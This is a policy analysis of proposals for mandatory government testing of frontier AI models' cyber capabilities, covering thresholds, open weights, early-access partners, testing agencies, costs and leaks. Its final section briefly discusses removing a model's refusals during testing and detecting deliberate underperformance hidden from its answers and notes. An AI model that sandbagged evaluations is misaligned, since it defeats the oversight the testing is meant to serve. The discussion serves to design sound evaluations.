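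The choice of test could determine which models a law covers. A law that covered any model able to finish AISI's simulated network attack would have included Kimi K3, while one that required a working browser exploit would have left it out. A developer could also release a half-trained version that falls below the threshold and publish the missing training later. To address this, Warner's bill covers models that someone could modify to perform dangerously well, but that wording might include almost any capable open-weight model.

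Developers cannot easily train a model to do well or badly on a classified benchmark, and officials can update it when they learn of a new method of attack. But secrecy also makes it hard for developers to prepare. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* warns that officials cannot build shared expectations with industry around criteria they cannot disclose. It adds that a developer could rush a model to market, since the process is voluntary, and that the order creates a second track for evaluations that CAISI had previously led.

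In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. She proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, with federal agencies keeping the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they would not depend on developers for money. They are less independent of the government, because they depend on the defence agencies that sponsor them.

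The hypothetical model might well exceed the NSA's threshold, but it would probably never reach the NSA, because the August framework apparently exempts open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026).

### What coverage could achieve against an open model

A law can cover a model whose weights are public, but controlling the model is harder. If the developer is American, a court can fine it, but nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. If the developer is abroad and has no American assets, even the fine may be impossible to collect. Congress could then impose legal duties on the American websites that distribute the weights or the American cloud companies that run the model.

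That idea has already met resistance. In July 2026, after reports that the administration was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, the Little Tech Association wrote to officials on behalf of 179 founders and companies. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the association wanted safeguards to depend on what a model can do, who uses it and how, not on whether its weights are public. Two days later, a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia and Mozilla argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington that week. All of these companies had a commercial stake, since cheap open models compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's products and bring business to companies that sell chips or cloud services.

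The coalition's argument is strong once attackers have the weights, because blocking American websites would then mainly inconvenience defenders. A test can still help before the weights are published. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, 11 days after launching the model, and the British and American assessment came out between those dates. Operators therefore had a few days' warning of what anyone would soon be able to download. A law could require a similar gap between launching a model and publishing its weights, at least for developers under its jurisdiction.

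The most workable design would probably use a cheap capability test to find dangerous models of any size, and use company size to decide who must pay for more thorough testing. It could still include a compute threshold, so that the largest developers know in advance to expect the full procedure.

### Who counts as a trusted partner?

The June order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities only in its instructions to CISA. It gives no criteria for trusted partners, so a rural hospital cannot assume it qualifies. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that membership may be one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America.

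Liu proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish "function-based" criteria for trusted partners, so that applicants would qualify because of what they do rather than their size or reputation. The criteria might include which services would stop if attackers disabled the applicant, or how many other organisations run code that it maintains. A small, little-known company that makes controllers for water pumps could then qualify, even though it is not an operator.

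Vaibhav Garg of Comcast made a similar demand at the June Broadband Breakfast panel. He compared the problem with the 1990s, when the software industry was working out how to coordinate the disclosure of flaws, and called for "a public and transparent and well-coordinated process" for widening access. Without one, he said, parties that infrastructure depends on might be left out. Published criteria would address part of this, because an overlooked vendor could see that it qualified and apply.

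However, the operators that most need early access can be the least able to use it. Amy Robertson of MITRE advised making sure that those who get early access can act on the findings and share what they learn. A rural hospital with one computer technician would fail that test, though it may need the help more than a large hospital group does. Published criteria could avoid this conflict by requiring an organisation to show technical ability before it gets the model, but only a need for protection before it gets the findings.

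### Who should go first?

Early places are limited, because every new user needs vetting and support. Each candidate for priority offers a different benefit.

| First in line | What defenders gain | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Large operators | Skilled staff can start at once, and each fix protects many customers | Smaller operators, and equipment that only a vendor can fix |
| Small operators | The weakest defences get attention | Most of the flaws, because few small operators can check or fix what the model finds |
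| Software and equipment vendors | One patch can reach every customer | Default passwords, open remote logins and products that vendors no longer support |
| Open-source maintainers | One fix can spread through many vendors' products | Proprietary code, and products whose makers never adopt the fix |
| ISACs | One partner can warn a whole sector | Organisations that have not joined, and members that cannot act on a warning |

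Small operators would rarely get early access if places were awarded only by the number of people likely to benefit. To rank as high as a city water utility that serves 2 million people, a town utility that serves 10,000 would have to be 200 times as likely to turn its access into a useful fix. A vendor whose pump controller is used in 400 such towns reaches 4 million people, so it would outrank the city utility if both were equally likely to fix a flaw and the towns installed the vendor's patch.

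Customer counts can understate an operator's importance, because a rural hospital may be the only one within an hour's drive. That justifies protecting the hospital, but not necessarily giving it an account. The three kinds of operator named in the order would need different help. A few companies, such as Fiserv and Jack Henry, provide the core banking systems of most American community banks, so admitting those companies would protect thousands of banks at once. A local utility is harder to protect through its vendors, because it may have connected old equipment in its own way, and someone has to examine that particular network. A hospital needs both kinds of help, since it depends on the makers of its infusion pumps and scanners but also runs its own network.

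Vendors and open-source maintainers are therefore the best candidates for the first early-access places. Large operators should come soon after, because only they can search their own configurations and they have the staff to do it. ISACs could pass the findings to small operators, but someone would also have to reach the utilities that have never joined one. Jay Harmon of BorderHawk was especially worried about rural and small telecom providers. He pointed out that an attacker's AI can find a way into a company's network from outside, so a provider is exposed even if it uses no AI itself.

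A serious weakness of this order is that it relies on vendors to put infrastructure ahead of their more profitable customers, and on small operators to install patches they did not ask for. An equipment maker could use its early access to look for flaws in its newest product while a 15-year-old controller stayed vulnerable in hundreds of pumping stations. A mandate could make early access conditional on searching older products too, or on publishing ways to protect equipment that will never get a patch.

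### Would officials reward friends and punish critics?

If officials help decide who gets a powerful tool first, they could use that power for political ends. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, called the June order a step in the right direction but worried that its vagueness leaves the executive too much discretion. He warned of "potential weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration" (quoted in Vigliarolo, 2026, *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*).

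Others had similar concerns. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told Vigliarolo that gaps in the order could let officials pick winners and losers, though he preferred the order to the informal approach that came before. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which generally opposes regulation, also noted the government's growing role in selecting partners. The objection does not depend on opposing regulation, since a supporter of strict AI rules could just as easily raise it about an administration they distrusted.

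Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* argues that the danger is already real. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was still open when Trump signed the order. But Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that other parts of the government, including the NSA, kept working with Anthropic during the dispute. The case shows that a department may use its powers against a developer it is in a dispute with, but not that officials have refused a utility or hospital early access for political reasons.

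Defenders of a government role can reply that private selection is no more accountable. No public body reviewed Anthropic's choice of the first organisations to get Mythos Preview. A developer has a commercial reason to favour large customers, and it doesn't have to explain to a water utility why it was rejected.

The reply is fair, but the two cases are not equivalent. Anthropic has at least published what each of its access tiers requires, which the administration has not done for trusted partners. A hospital that Anthropic turns down can also apply to OpenAI, while a single government list could exclude it from every developer's newest model at once. And officials can punish a critic in ways a company cannot, such as cancelling contracts or opening investigations.

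The Constitution binds the government, though, and mostly does not bind private companies. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use their power over private companies to punish or suppress views they dislike. The June order creates no new right to sue, but it cannot take away a constitutional one. A bank that lost its place after criticising the president would have a case against the government that it would not have against Anthropic. Its main problem would be proving the motive, because if nobody knows the criteria, officials can always say that the bank failed one of them.

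Published criteria help applicants and are the best protection against favouritism. Congress could also require written reasons for each refusal, an appeal to someone outside the selecting agency, and yearly figures on applications and admissions by sector and size. The figures would reveal a pattern, such as the exclusion of utilities in one party's states, without revealing to attackers which organisations have the model.

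### Access for allies and foreign operators

Foreign operators depend on both the American developer and the American government, which can withdraw access the developer has granted. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the partial easing of restrictions on 26 June limited Mythos 5 to approved American institutions, with exemptions for certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff. When foreign customers got Fable 5 back, it had tighter safeguards.

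President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. ENISA and several national cyber agencies have access through Glasswing or Daybreak, but the developers have not promised that this access would survive another order from Washington, so it does not answer Macron's objection. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, other leading developers have reportedly accepted a government right to approve customers for their most advanced systems.

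The Trump administration had asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to give unreleased models to UK AISI, but reversed that request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters summarised in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's spokespeople had commented. The reversal lets British officials study new models before release again, but it does not give a British hospital or power company the right to use one.

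A formal list of favoured countries would be more predictable, and the United States has tried one. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that gave preferential access to 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Australia, and limited access for most other countries, including India and Poland. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the hypothetical small model would have been exempt on both counts. Allies outside the favoured group objected strongly, and the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. Poland's later admission to Daybreak suggests that a country's place on such a list may be a poor guide to whether its defenders can be trusted with a model.

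Other governments have accepted conditions or invested in alternatives. The United Arab Emirates agreed to American export terms and to limits on its cooperation with China in return for closer access to American AI. Japan is paying for some domestic models as a fallback, and India supports models trained on Indian languages for uses such as health and education. Woodward and Rogoyski think older or open models can do much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and prioritizing patches. They do not expect any country besides the United States and China to build frontier models independently, so they recommend that other governments negotiate guaranteed access.

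American operators have their own reason to want foreign defenders included, because American plants use control equipment made by Siemens of Germany, Schneider Electric of France and ABB of Switzerland. If only American organisations got early access, a utility in Texas might have to wait for a patch from a European vendor that had not yet seen the model. But admitting foreign vendors increases the risk that a model or a list of flaws will leak, and an allied government could use either for spying. Giving vendors only the findings about their own products would limit both risks.

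Warner's bill barely addresses whether foreign operators should be covered. It defines critical infrastructure by what is vital to the United States, so a Canadian company that sends electricity across the border might qualify for the NSA's test-bed, but a hospital in London would not.

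## Who would run the system, and who would pay?

A mandate would create five tasks: setting the capability threshold, testing models, choosing the operators that get early access, triaging flaws and passing them on, and enforcing the rules. Several American bodies already do parts of this voluntarily, but their funding, skills and legal authority vary widely.

| Job | Who does it in late 2026 | Who else could do it |
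|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | The director of the NSA, with a classified benchmark | A board based at NIST, as in Warner's bill; CAISSI |
| Test models | Developers, CAISSI, the NSA and other agencies | Federally funded research centres, licensed private auditors, an industry body |
| Choose partners | Developers, alone or with the government | The NSA, as in Warner's bill; sector regulators |
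| Sort and pass on flaws | A Treasury-led clearinghouse, vendors, open-source maintainers, ISACs | CISA alone; hubs run by industry |
| Enforce | Nobody against developers, since there is no federal duty to test; sector regulators against some operators | The Attorney General, the Commerce secretary, a new agency |

### CAISSI and the NSA

CAISI is the obvious civilian tester, but it is small, and no statute protects it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set it up. An Albanian summary of an Associated Press report, *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI.

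Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, which seems to draw on the same AP report, reports that the centre hired a director in April and lost him within days, and that his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST now runs the centre as acting director. It has stopped publishing its research, although it helped write the October guidance on testing incidents.

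In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told AP that political appointees could soften findings to suit the industry, while others thought being near the president might bring CAISSI more money and influence. The critics have the stronger case as long as the findings are unpublished, because outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone had softened them.

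The NSA has the money, classified computers and security-cleared staff that CAISSI lacks. Its own budget is secret, but the National Intelligence Program, which helps fund it, got $78.1 billion in fiscal 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology argues that classified computers and cleared staff are the scarce resources. She points out that running a finished model is fairly inexpensive, while hiring experts who could earn industry salaries is expensive.

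Two draft House bills would authorise very different levels of funding for the civilian centre. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $300 million over fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and let the centre pay experts more than normal government salaries, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would authorise $20 million a year and special pay for at most 15 experts. It would give the centre no regulatory power and bar any government body from regulating a developer based on information that the developer gave the centre. Under either bill, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

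The UK's AI Security Institute has several times the budget of CAISI, its US counterpart, but unlike the EU AI Office, it has no power to make developers cooperate.

### Would the testers finish in time?

OpenAI's June proposal for compulsory CAISI evaluations would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead.

Suppose that five leading developers each release a model every 49 days, the median gap that R&D World cited, and that each review occupies one team for the full 21 days in Warner's bill. That gives a rough average of 2.1 reviews under way at once (5 × 21 ÷ 49). Even three teams might not be enough, because releases don't arrive evenly, and a model that has to wait for a free team cannot get a full review before the 21-day deadline.

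If releases come at random, the share that finds all *c* teams busy follows Erlang's formula, which telephone engineers use to estimate how often callers will find every line engaged:

(*a*^*c* ÷ *c*!) ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*² ÷ 2! + … + *a*^*c* ÷ *c*!)

| Review teams | Models released without a full review |
|---|---|
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 5% |

The real figures could be worse, because developers often time launches to respond to a rival's, or better, if many releases are minor updates that need only a short check.

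Five teams of ten people would cost $20 million a year, assuming $400,000 per person including overheads. That is twice CAISSI's present budget and the full amount the Science Committee's draft would authorise. The draft's 15 specially paid experts would be enough for three per team. A budget of $100 million would leave room for secure computing and other work.

Testers could also start earlier if evaluators were embedded with the developer and followed each model through training. Much of the testing would then be finished by the time the legal deadline starts to run. Bank supervisors have long stationed examiners at the largest banks in a similar way. OpenAI moved partly in this direction in June, when it proposed periodic outside assessments of models that developers use internally. It argued that tests triggered by a release give governments too little visibility. Embedded evaluators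 could also catch containment failures like July's long before a model is released.

Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day can come to share the staff's view of what is safe. They are even less independent if the company pays them or can remove them. A law could let the government choose the evaluators, rotate them and guarantee that they can speak privately with the regulator.

### The NSA's double role

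In her Federation of American Scientists article, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it with no outside check. Her objection applies whether the benchmark misses a dangerous model or flags a harmless one. A miss may stay hidden until someone uses the model in an attack, while the developer of a wrongly flagged model loses up to 30 days and cannot check why.

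Many regulators both write and apply their standards, but this is riskier at the NSA. Regulators usually publish their standards, and companies can challenge their decisions in court, whereas the NSA's benchmark is classified and the order gives developers no appeal. The NSA also has an interest in the models it judges because it does its own hacking.

Liu proposes assessment by federally funded research centres, based on FedRAMP, the programme in which outside assessors examine cloud services for the government. She thinks the extra time and money would be manageable, because the centres already work under defence contracts.

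Khan doubts that outside assessors are needed. She argues that the FedRAMP approach suits a government with more products than it can examine, whereas there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers could start sooner and would not depend on the companies they test. Her objection is mainly to private firms that developers hire, so it applies less to Liu's research centres, which take no money from developers.

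Warner's bill would end the NSA's control of the standard by giving the tests to a board at NIST. A cheaper fix under the present order would be for a research centre to retest a sample of models every year, including some that the NSA had cleared. The government could publish how often the centre and the NSA disagreed without revealing the benchmark.

### Private auditors and an industry body

Using private auditors would spare the government most of the hiring, but Khan writes that a pool of qualified frontier AI auditors does not meaningfully exist yet. Demand for auditors may also grow if Congress passes a new version of the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan is reworking the bill to add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build new models. They say she may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

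The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports the industry group NetChoice's objection that the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft could put trade secrets at risk. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen had the opposite worry, that the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to pursue violations. His point applies to every version of a mandate, because only the government can punish the violations that auditors report.

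Leading AI companies want an industry body modeled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator. FINRA's members fund it, so it can hire at market salaries without waiting for Congress. However, FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so none can easily dominate it. An AI version might have five large members, each with a fifth of the votes and a direct interest in the standard. It would need a strong public supervisor, so the problem of staffing CAISSI would remain.

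Other bills would involve more agencies in enforcement. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists one that would let the Homeland Security secretary order the shutdown of AI systems after certain catastrophic incidents, and another that would pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency exists. If several of these bills passed, a developer could face emergency orders from two departments, each applying a different test.

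### Gold Eagle since June

The June order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The administration announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. It was already running by then, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. According to Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, the White House said that Gold Eagle had begun collecting reports from several industries, coordinating their validation and helping to get patches installed. The White House does not seem to have published how many flaws the clearinghouse has handled.

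Gold Eagle cannot order fixes. Mayer Brown (2026) places it between the software companies that write patches and the operators that install them. At the launch, SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not named an agency to run daily operations. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* later listed the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as managers.

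Gold Eagle has no obvious new money either. The White House said the programme uses "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*. Reports arrive through VINCE, a platform run by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that the centre lacks funding for enough analysts. Without more money, reports could sit unreviewed for weeks or months, which might use up an entire head start. Liu names the same institute as a possible assessor of frontier models, so it could be short of staff for both jobs.

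The experts interviewed for that article disagreed about which parts of the job are worth doing:

- Scanning. Moussouris doubted that the clearinghouse could stop duplicate searches, since researchers around the world will look wherever they like. Coordinating the government's own scans seemed more realistic to her.
- Validation. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thought that the need was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have got better at separating real flaws from false alarms. Moussouris still saw real value in removing false and duplicate reports before they reach maintainers.
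- Advice to operators. This had the most support. The government knows which flaws foreign spies and criminal gangs are likely to use, and it can tell a utility what to do when no patch is available.

Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, thought the private sector was already doing the job well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and Chainguard have each launched a coordination project, but these projects mostly help people who write software. A small water company needs someone to tell it which of this month's hundreds of patches matter to its pumps, and the experts most wanted the government to provide this service.

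It is also uncertain whether companies would take part. Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank reporting its flaws to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The system relies on the liability protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Congress has extended that law only to 11 December 2026, though the House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035. The Senate had not started debating its own version when 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If the protections lapsed, many companies' lawyers would probably tell them to stop sharing information.

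At a hearing in June, Senator Warner argued that a purely voluntary scheme would put the banking system at risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the order struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety" (FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026)). A duty to report flaws would bring reports to the clearinghouse faster. With too few analysts, the backlog would grow, so Congress would need to fund more of them before imposing the duty.

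### Can CISA do its part?

Stamos and Moussouris both questioned choosing the Treasury to lead. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos Preview, which helps explain the choice, but the Treasury has no history of coordinating software fixes. Its own security came into question in November, when its financial crimes bureau took systems offline after an intruder got in (Arghire, 2026, *US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident*).

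CISA has the experience and the legal mandate to run the system. Stamos said that the Trump administration had hollowed out the agency, ended an important mechanism for working with industry and frozen many of its partnerships with operators. He wants the government to restaff CISA and rebuild those relationships instead of creating something new. Stamos is a critic arguing for a position, but outsiders have other reasons to doubt the agency. Luta Security points out that keys to CISA's cloud account were in a public code repository for six months.

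Its planning has also fallen behind. Presidential policy requires an updated security plan for each of 16 infrastructure sectors every two years, but some are more than a decade old, according to *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country's Cybersecurity Plans* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Those plans predate any model that could find a zero-day. Warner's bill would give CISA nine months to update all 16 with the agencies responsible for each sector, or about 17 days per plan, and would then require new versions every two years.

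The bill could make early access more useful, because a good sector plan would identify the vendors whose products matter most and the people to call about a flaw. But the bill gives more work to an agency that has missed the same deadline for years, and Warner did not mention extra money in his announcement.

CISA might do better to leave some sectors to regulators that already know their operators. Federal supervisors examine banks regularly and can order them to fix weaknesses. At a House hearing in early December, Federal Reserve vice chair Michelle Bowman said the Fed works "very closely" with banks on using AI models to find and patch flaws (FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*). The power grid has mandatory patching rules, but water utilities have nothing as strong, so CISA's help matters most for them.

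### What would it cost?

The government's share of the cost is the easiest to estimate. At the pace assumed above, five developers would release about 37 models a year. CAISSI's present budget would provide about $270,000 per model, and the $100 million a year in the House draft would provide about $2.7 million. Both figures overstate the money available for testing, since the centre has other duties.

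Developers already run many of the tests. A mandate would also require them to decide whether a model is covered, move its weights securely and help outsiders run it. King & Spalding advises developers to prepare for these tasks but does not estimate their cost. For a large company, the cost would probably be small compared with the revenue lost to any delay.

That loss depends on whether testing can run alongside the developer's other preparations. Suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion a year, its new model will raise revenue by 5% from the day of release, and half of the extra revenue is profit. Each day of delay then costs the developer about $1.4 million in profit. If the review takes *D* days and other pre-release work would take *L* days anyway, doing both at once delays the release by *D* − *L* days, or not at all if *L* is longer.

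| Length of review | No overlap | 14 days overlap | 30 days overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | $29 million | $10 million | None |
| 30 days | $41 million | $22 million | None |
| 90 days | $123 million | $104 million | $82 million |

The 5% and the profit margin are guesses, and a developer that lost customers to a rival during the wait would lose more than the table shows. Still, the table helps explain why David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He said companies could comply without delaying their releases, which is true if they need about 30 days of preparation anyway and give the government a nearly finished model at the start of that period. Any time reserved for trusted partners would be added to the 30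 days.

Using the model may cost operators less than checking and fixing what it finds. Suppose a town water utility has a model read 200 million tokens and write 10 million. At the prices Anthropic set for Mythos Preview after partners' free credits ran out, that would cost $6,250. Suppose staff or contractors then spend four hours checking each of 50 findings and 16 hours fixing each of the 20 that prove real. At $100 an hour, their labour would cost $52,000. Free credits would cover about a ninth of the $58,250 total.

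### Who should pay?

It makes most sense for taxpayers to pay for setting the threshold, enforcing the rules and helping small operators. An attack on a hospital or power company hurts many people who are not its customers, so neither the developer nor the operator has enough reason to prevent it. But Congress may provide the money late or not at all. In early December, the Energy Department, which would do the testing under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, was still operating on a stopgap budget that expired on the 11th.

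Fees on developers would be a steadier source of money. New York already plans to charge large developers for its new office, and American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992, in return for faster decisions. A similar arrangement could appeal to AI companies: if a day's delay costs a developer $1.4 million, it should be willing to pay for a team that finishes a week sooner. Raising $100 million a year from five developers with annual revenue of $20 billion each would take 0.1% of that revenue. The government should collect the money and assign the testers itself, because a developer that hires its own tester can replace one whose findings it dislikes.

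Free credits already exist and cost the public nothing. Companies have also pledged $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support to the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI research programme, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. But credits pay for the part of the work that a utility can most easily afford. They also run out and tie the utility to the company that gave them. A developer that wanted to help could pay for engineers to install patches.

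Finally, operators could pass the cost on to their customers. If a town of 10,000 people has 4,000 water connections, the $58,250 comes to nearly $15 a household. For a city utility with 800,000 connections, it would be about seven cents, which customers would hardly notice, and even a job 20 times as large would cost each household less than $1.50. Rob Nichols, who heads the American Bankers Association, made a related point about banks when he welcomed the order, saying its success would depend on organisations of every size getting timely intelligence and effective tools (ABA Banking Journal, *Trump signs order to strengthen cybersecurity from AI-enabled threats*, 2026). Large operators can reasonably charge their customers, but small ones need public money or a fund raised from developers.

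### Would a mandate favour large firms?

Testing has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of it, while one with $500 million would spend 1%. A 40-person company whose model is good at hacking might not be able to pay. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's proposal to a tollbooth that a startup reaches as it tries to enter the frontier tier. She writes that whether these checks protect incumbents depends on where the threshold is set and who pays.

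The FRONTIER Act requires an outside assessment, its most expensive check, only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue. Warner's bill has no size threshold for developers, but they would mainly have to hand over files and wait while the government did the testing. Waiting could still hurt a startup with one product and a few months of cash more than a company with several products on sale.

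Voluntary early access favours large firms as well. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford to give defenders large amounts of free credit, and both gain customers and goodwill from it. A startup running its own programme would have to vet every hospital itself. A public test-bed and a shared list of approved partners would let it reach the same operators cheaply. The burden on small developers is therefore a good reason to fund their tests from public money or a levy on large developers, but a weaker reason to exempt them, since a small company can also build a dangerous model.

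### Would delay help Chinese rivals?

"In the AI race, every day counts," Sacks wrote. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months. If that is a rough measure of the US lead over China, a 21-day wait with no overlap would use up 10% to 18% of the lead. A 90-day wait would use up 43% to 75%, so Sacks's objection to delay was much stronger against the draft order that Trump abandoned in May.

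The loss would also happen only once. If every American release moved back three weeks, the releases would still come 49 days apart, and the American lead would not shrink further with each model. A review delays sales, but the developer can keep training the next model and use the finished one internally while the testers work. Over time, lower revenue and later customer feedback could slow research too, but three weeks of either is unlikely to decide the race.

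A delay can even hold back rivals that rely on distillation, because they can't easily collect a model's answers until it is on sale. Losing customers is the more immediate worry, since an American company that had to wait for a new model might try a Chinese one that anyone can download. It is hard to say how many would switch over a three-week wait, but a fixed wait they could plan for would give them less reason to switch than another sudden shutdown like the one in June.

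## How could confidential material be protected?

Even when a review causes no delay, a developer could lose control of its model if someone stole the testers' copy. A mandate would give more people access to four kinds of secrets.

| Secret | Who would newly hold it | What a leak would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The NSA, and any other body that stored a copy | Thieves could run the model without safeguards, permanently |
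| The developer's trade secrets, such as training methods and launch plans | Government testers, their contractors and perhaps a review board | Rivals could copy the methods or time their own launches |
| Unpatched flaws | Testers, the clearinghouse, vendors and operators | Attackers could use each flaw until its victims had patched |
| Operators' network details | Whoever ran the test-bed or scanned the network | Attackers would get a map that might stay accurate for years |

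Trade secrets could spread without being stolen. U.S. Senator Warner's bill would let experts who work for AI developers sit on its Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, whose closed sessions may cover "proprietary business information". An employee of one company might therefore hear about a rival's unreleased model. The bill bars members from deliberations and votes that would directly and materially benefit their employers, but it does not clearly stop them from reading the board's papers.

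### Leaks from restricted programmes

A handful of outsiders in a private online chat reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that they got in partly because one of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic. They still had access about two weeks later but had not used the model for attacks. Bloomberg's source said the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic was investigating and had found no sign that the access went beyond the contractor's environment.

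David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have gained access. He offered no evidence for that, though a foreign intelligence service has far more resources than a chat group.

Nobody reported that the group had copied the weights, so Anthropic could still shut it out. But people can partly copy a model without its weights. AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster* cites Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, had 16 million unauthorised exchanges with Anthropic's models through about 24,000 fake accounts. That averages fewer than 700 per account, which would be hard to tell from ordinary use. Twenty-five approved testers would each need about 30,000 exchanges a day to collect as many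 in 21 days. Staff would have a better chance of noticing that, although an automated search for flaws also produces heavy traffic.

Lists of unpatched flaws are another target. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that six weeks after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic had confirmed more than 1,500 serious flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had patched almost 100. Anyone who stole the list then would have learned of about 1,400 confirmed, unpatched flaws.

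Secrecy can also fail without theft, because other people may find the same flaw independently. In 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with the distributors of Linux to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared patches. Other people had found the same class of flaw independently and published it within hours, as The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* recounts. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. Better security at a government test site would not have prevented this disclosure.

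### Weights or a controlled interface?

Testers could send the model tasks through a controlled interface while the weights stayed on the developer's computers, instead of getting access to the weights as they would under Warner's bill. If the login details for an account leaked, the developer could close the account.

Testers who could use a model only through an interface would lose some useful methods. With the weights, they can retrain the model to remove its refusals, to see what a thief could do with it. They can also examine its internal calculations as it works, and perhaps detect deliberate underperformance that doesn't show in its answers or working notes. Having the weights also lets the NSA ask about a secret weakness in a foreign system without the developer's engineers seeing the question. An interface may therefore expose government secrets, although it protects the developer's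 better.

Testers can run most cyber tests without the model's weights. A developer can switch off its filters for approved testers, or train a version of the model that refuses less, and the testers can then run that model against a simulated network. They would have to trust that the developer had given them the right model and had not held back its abilities.

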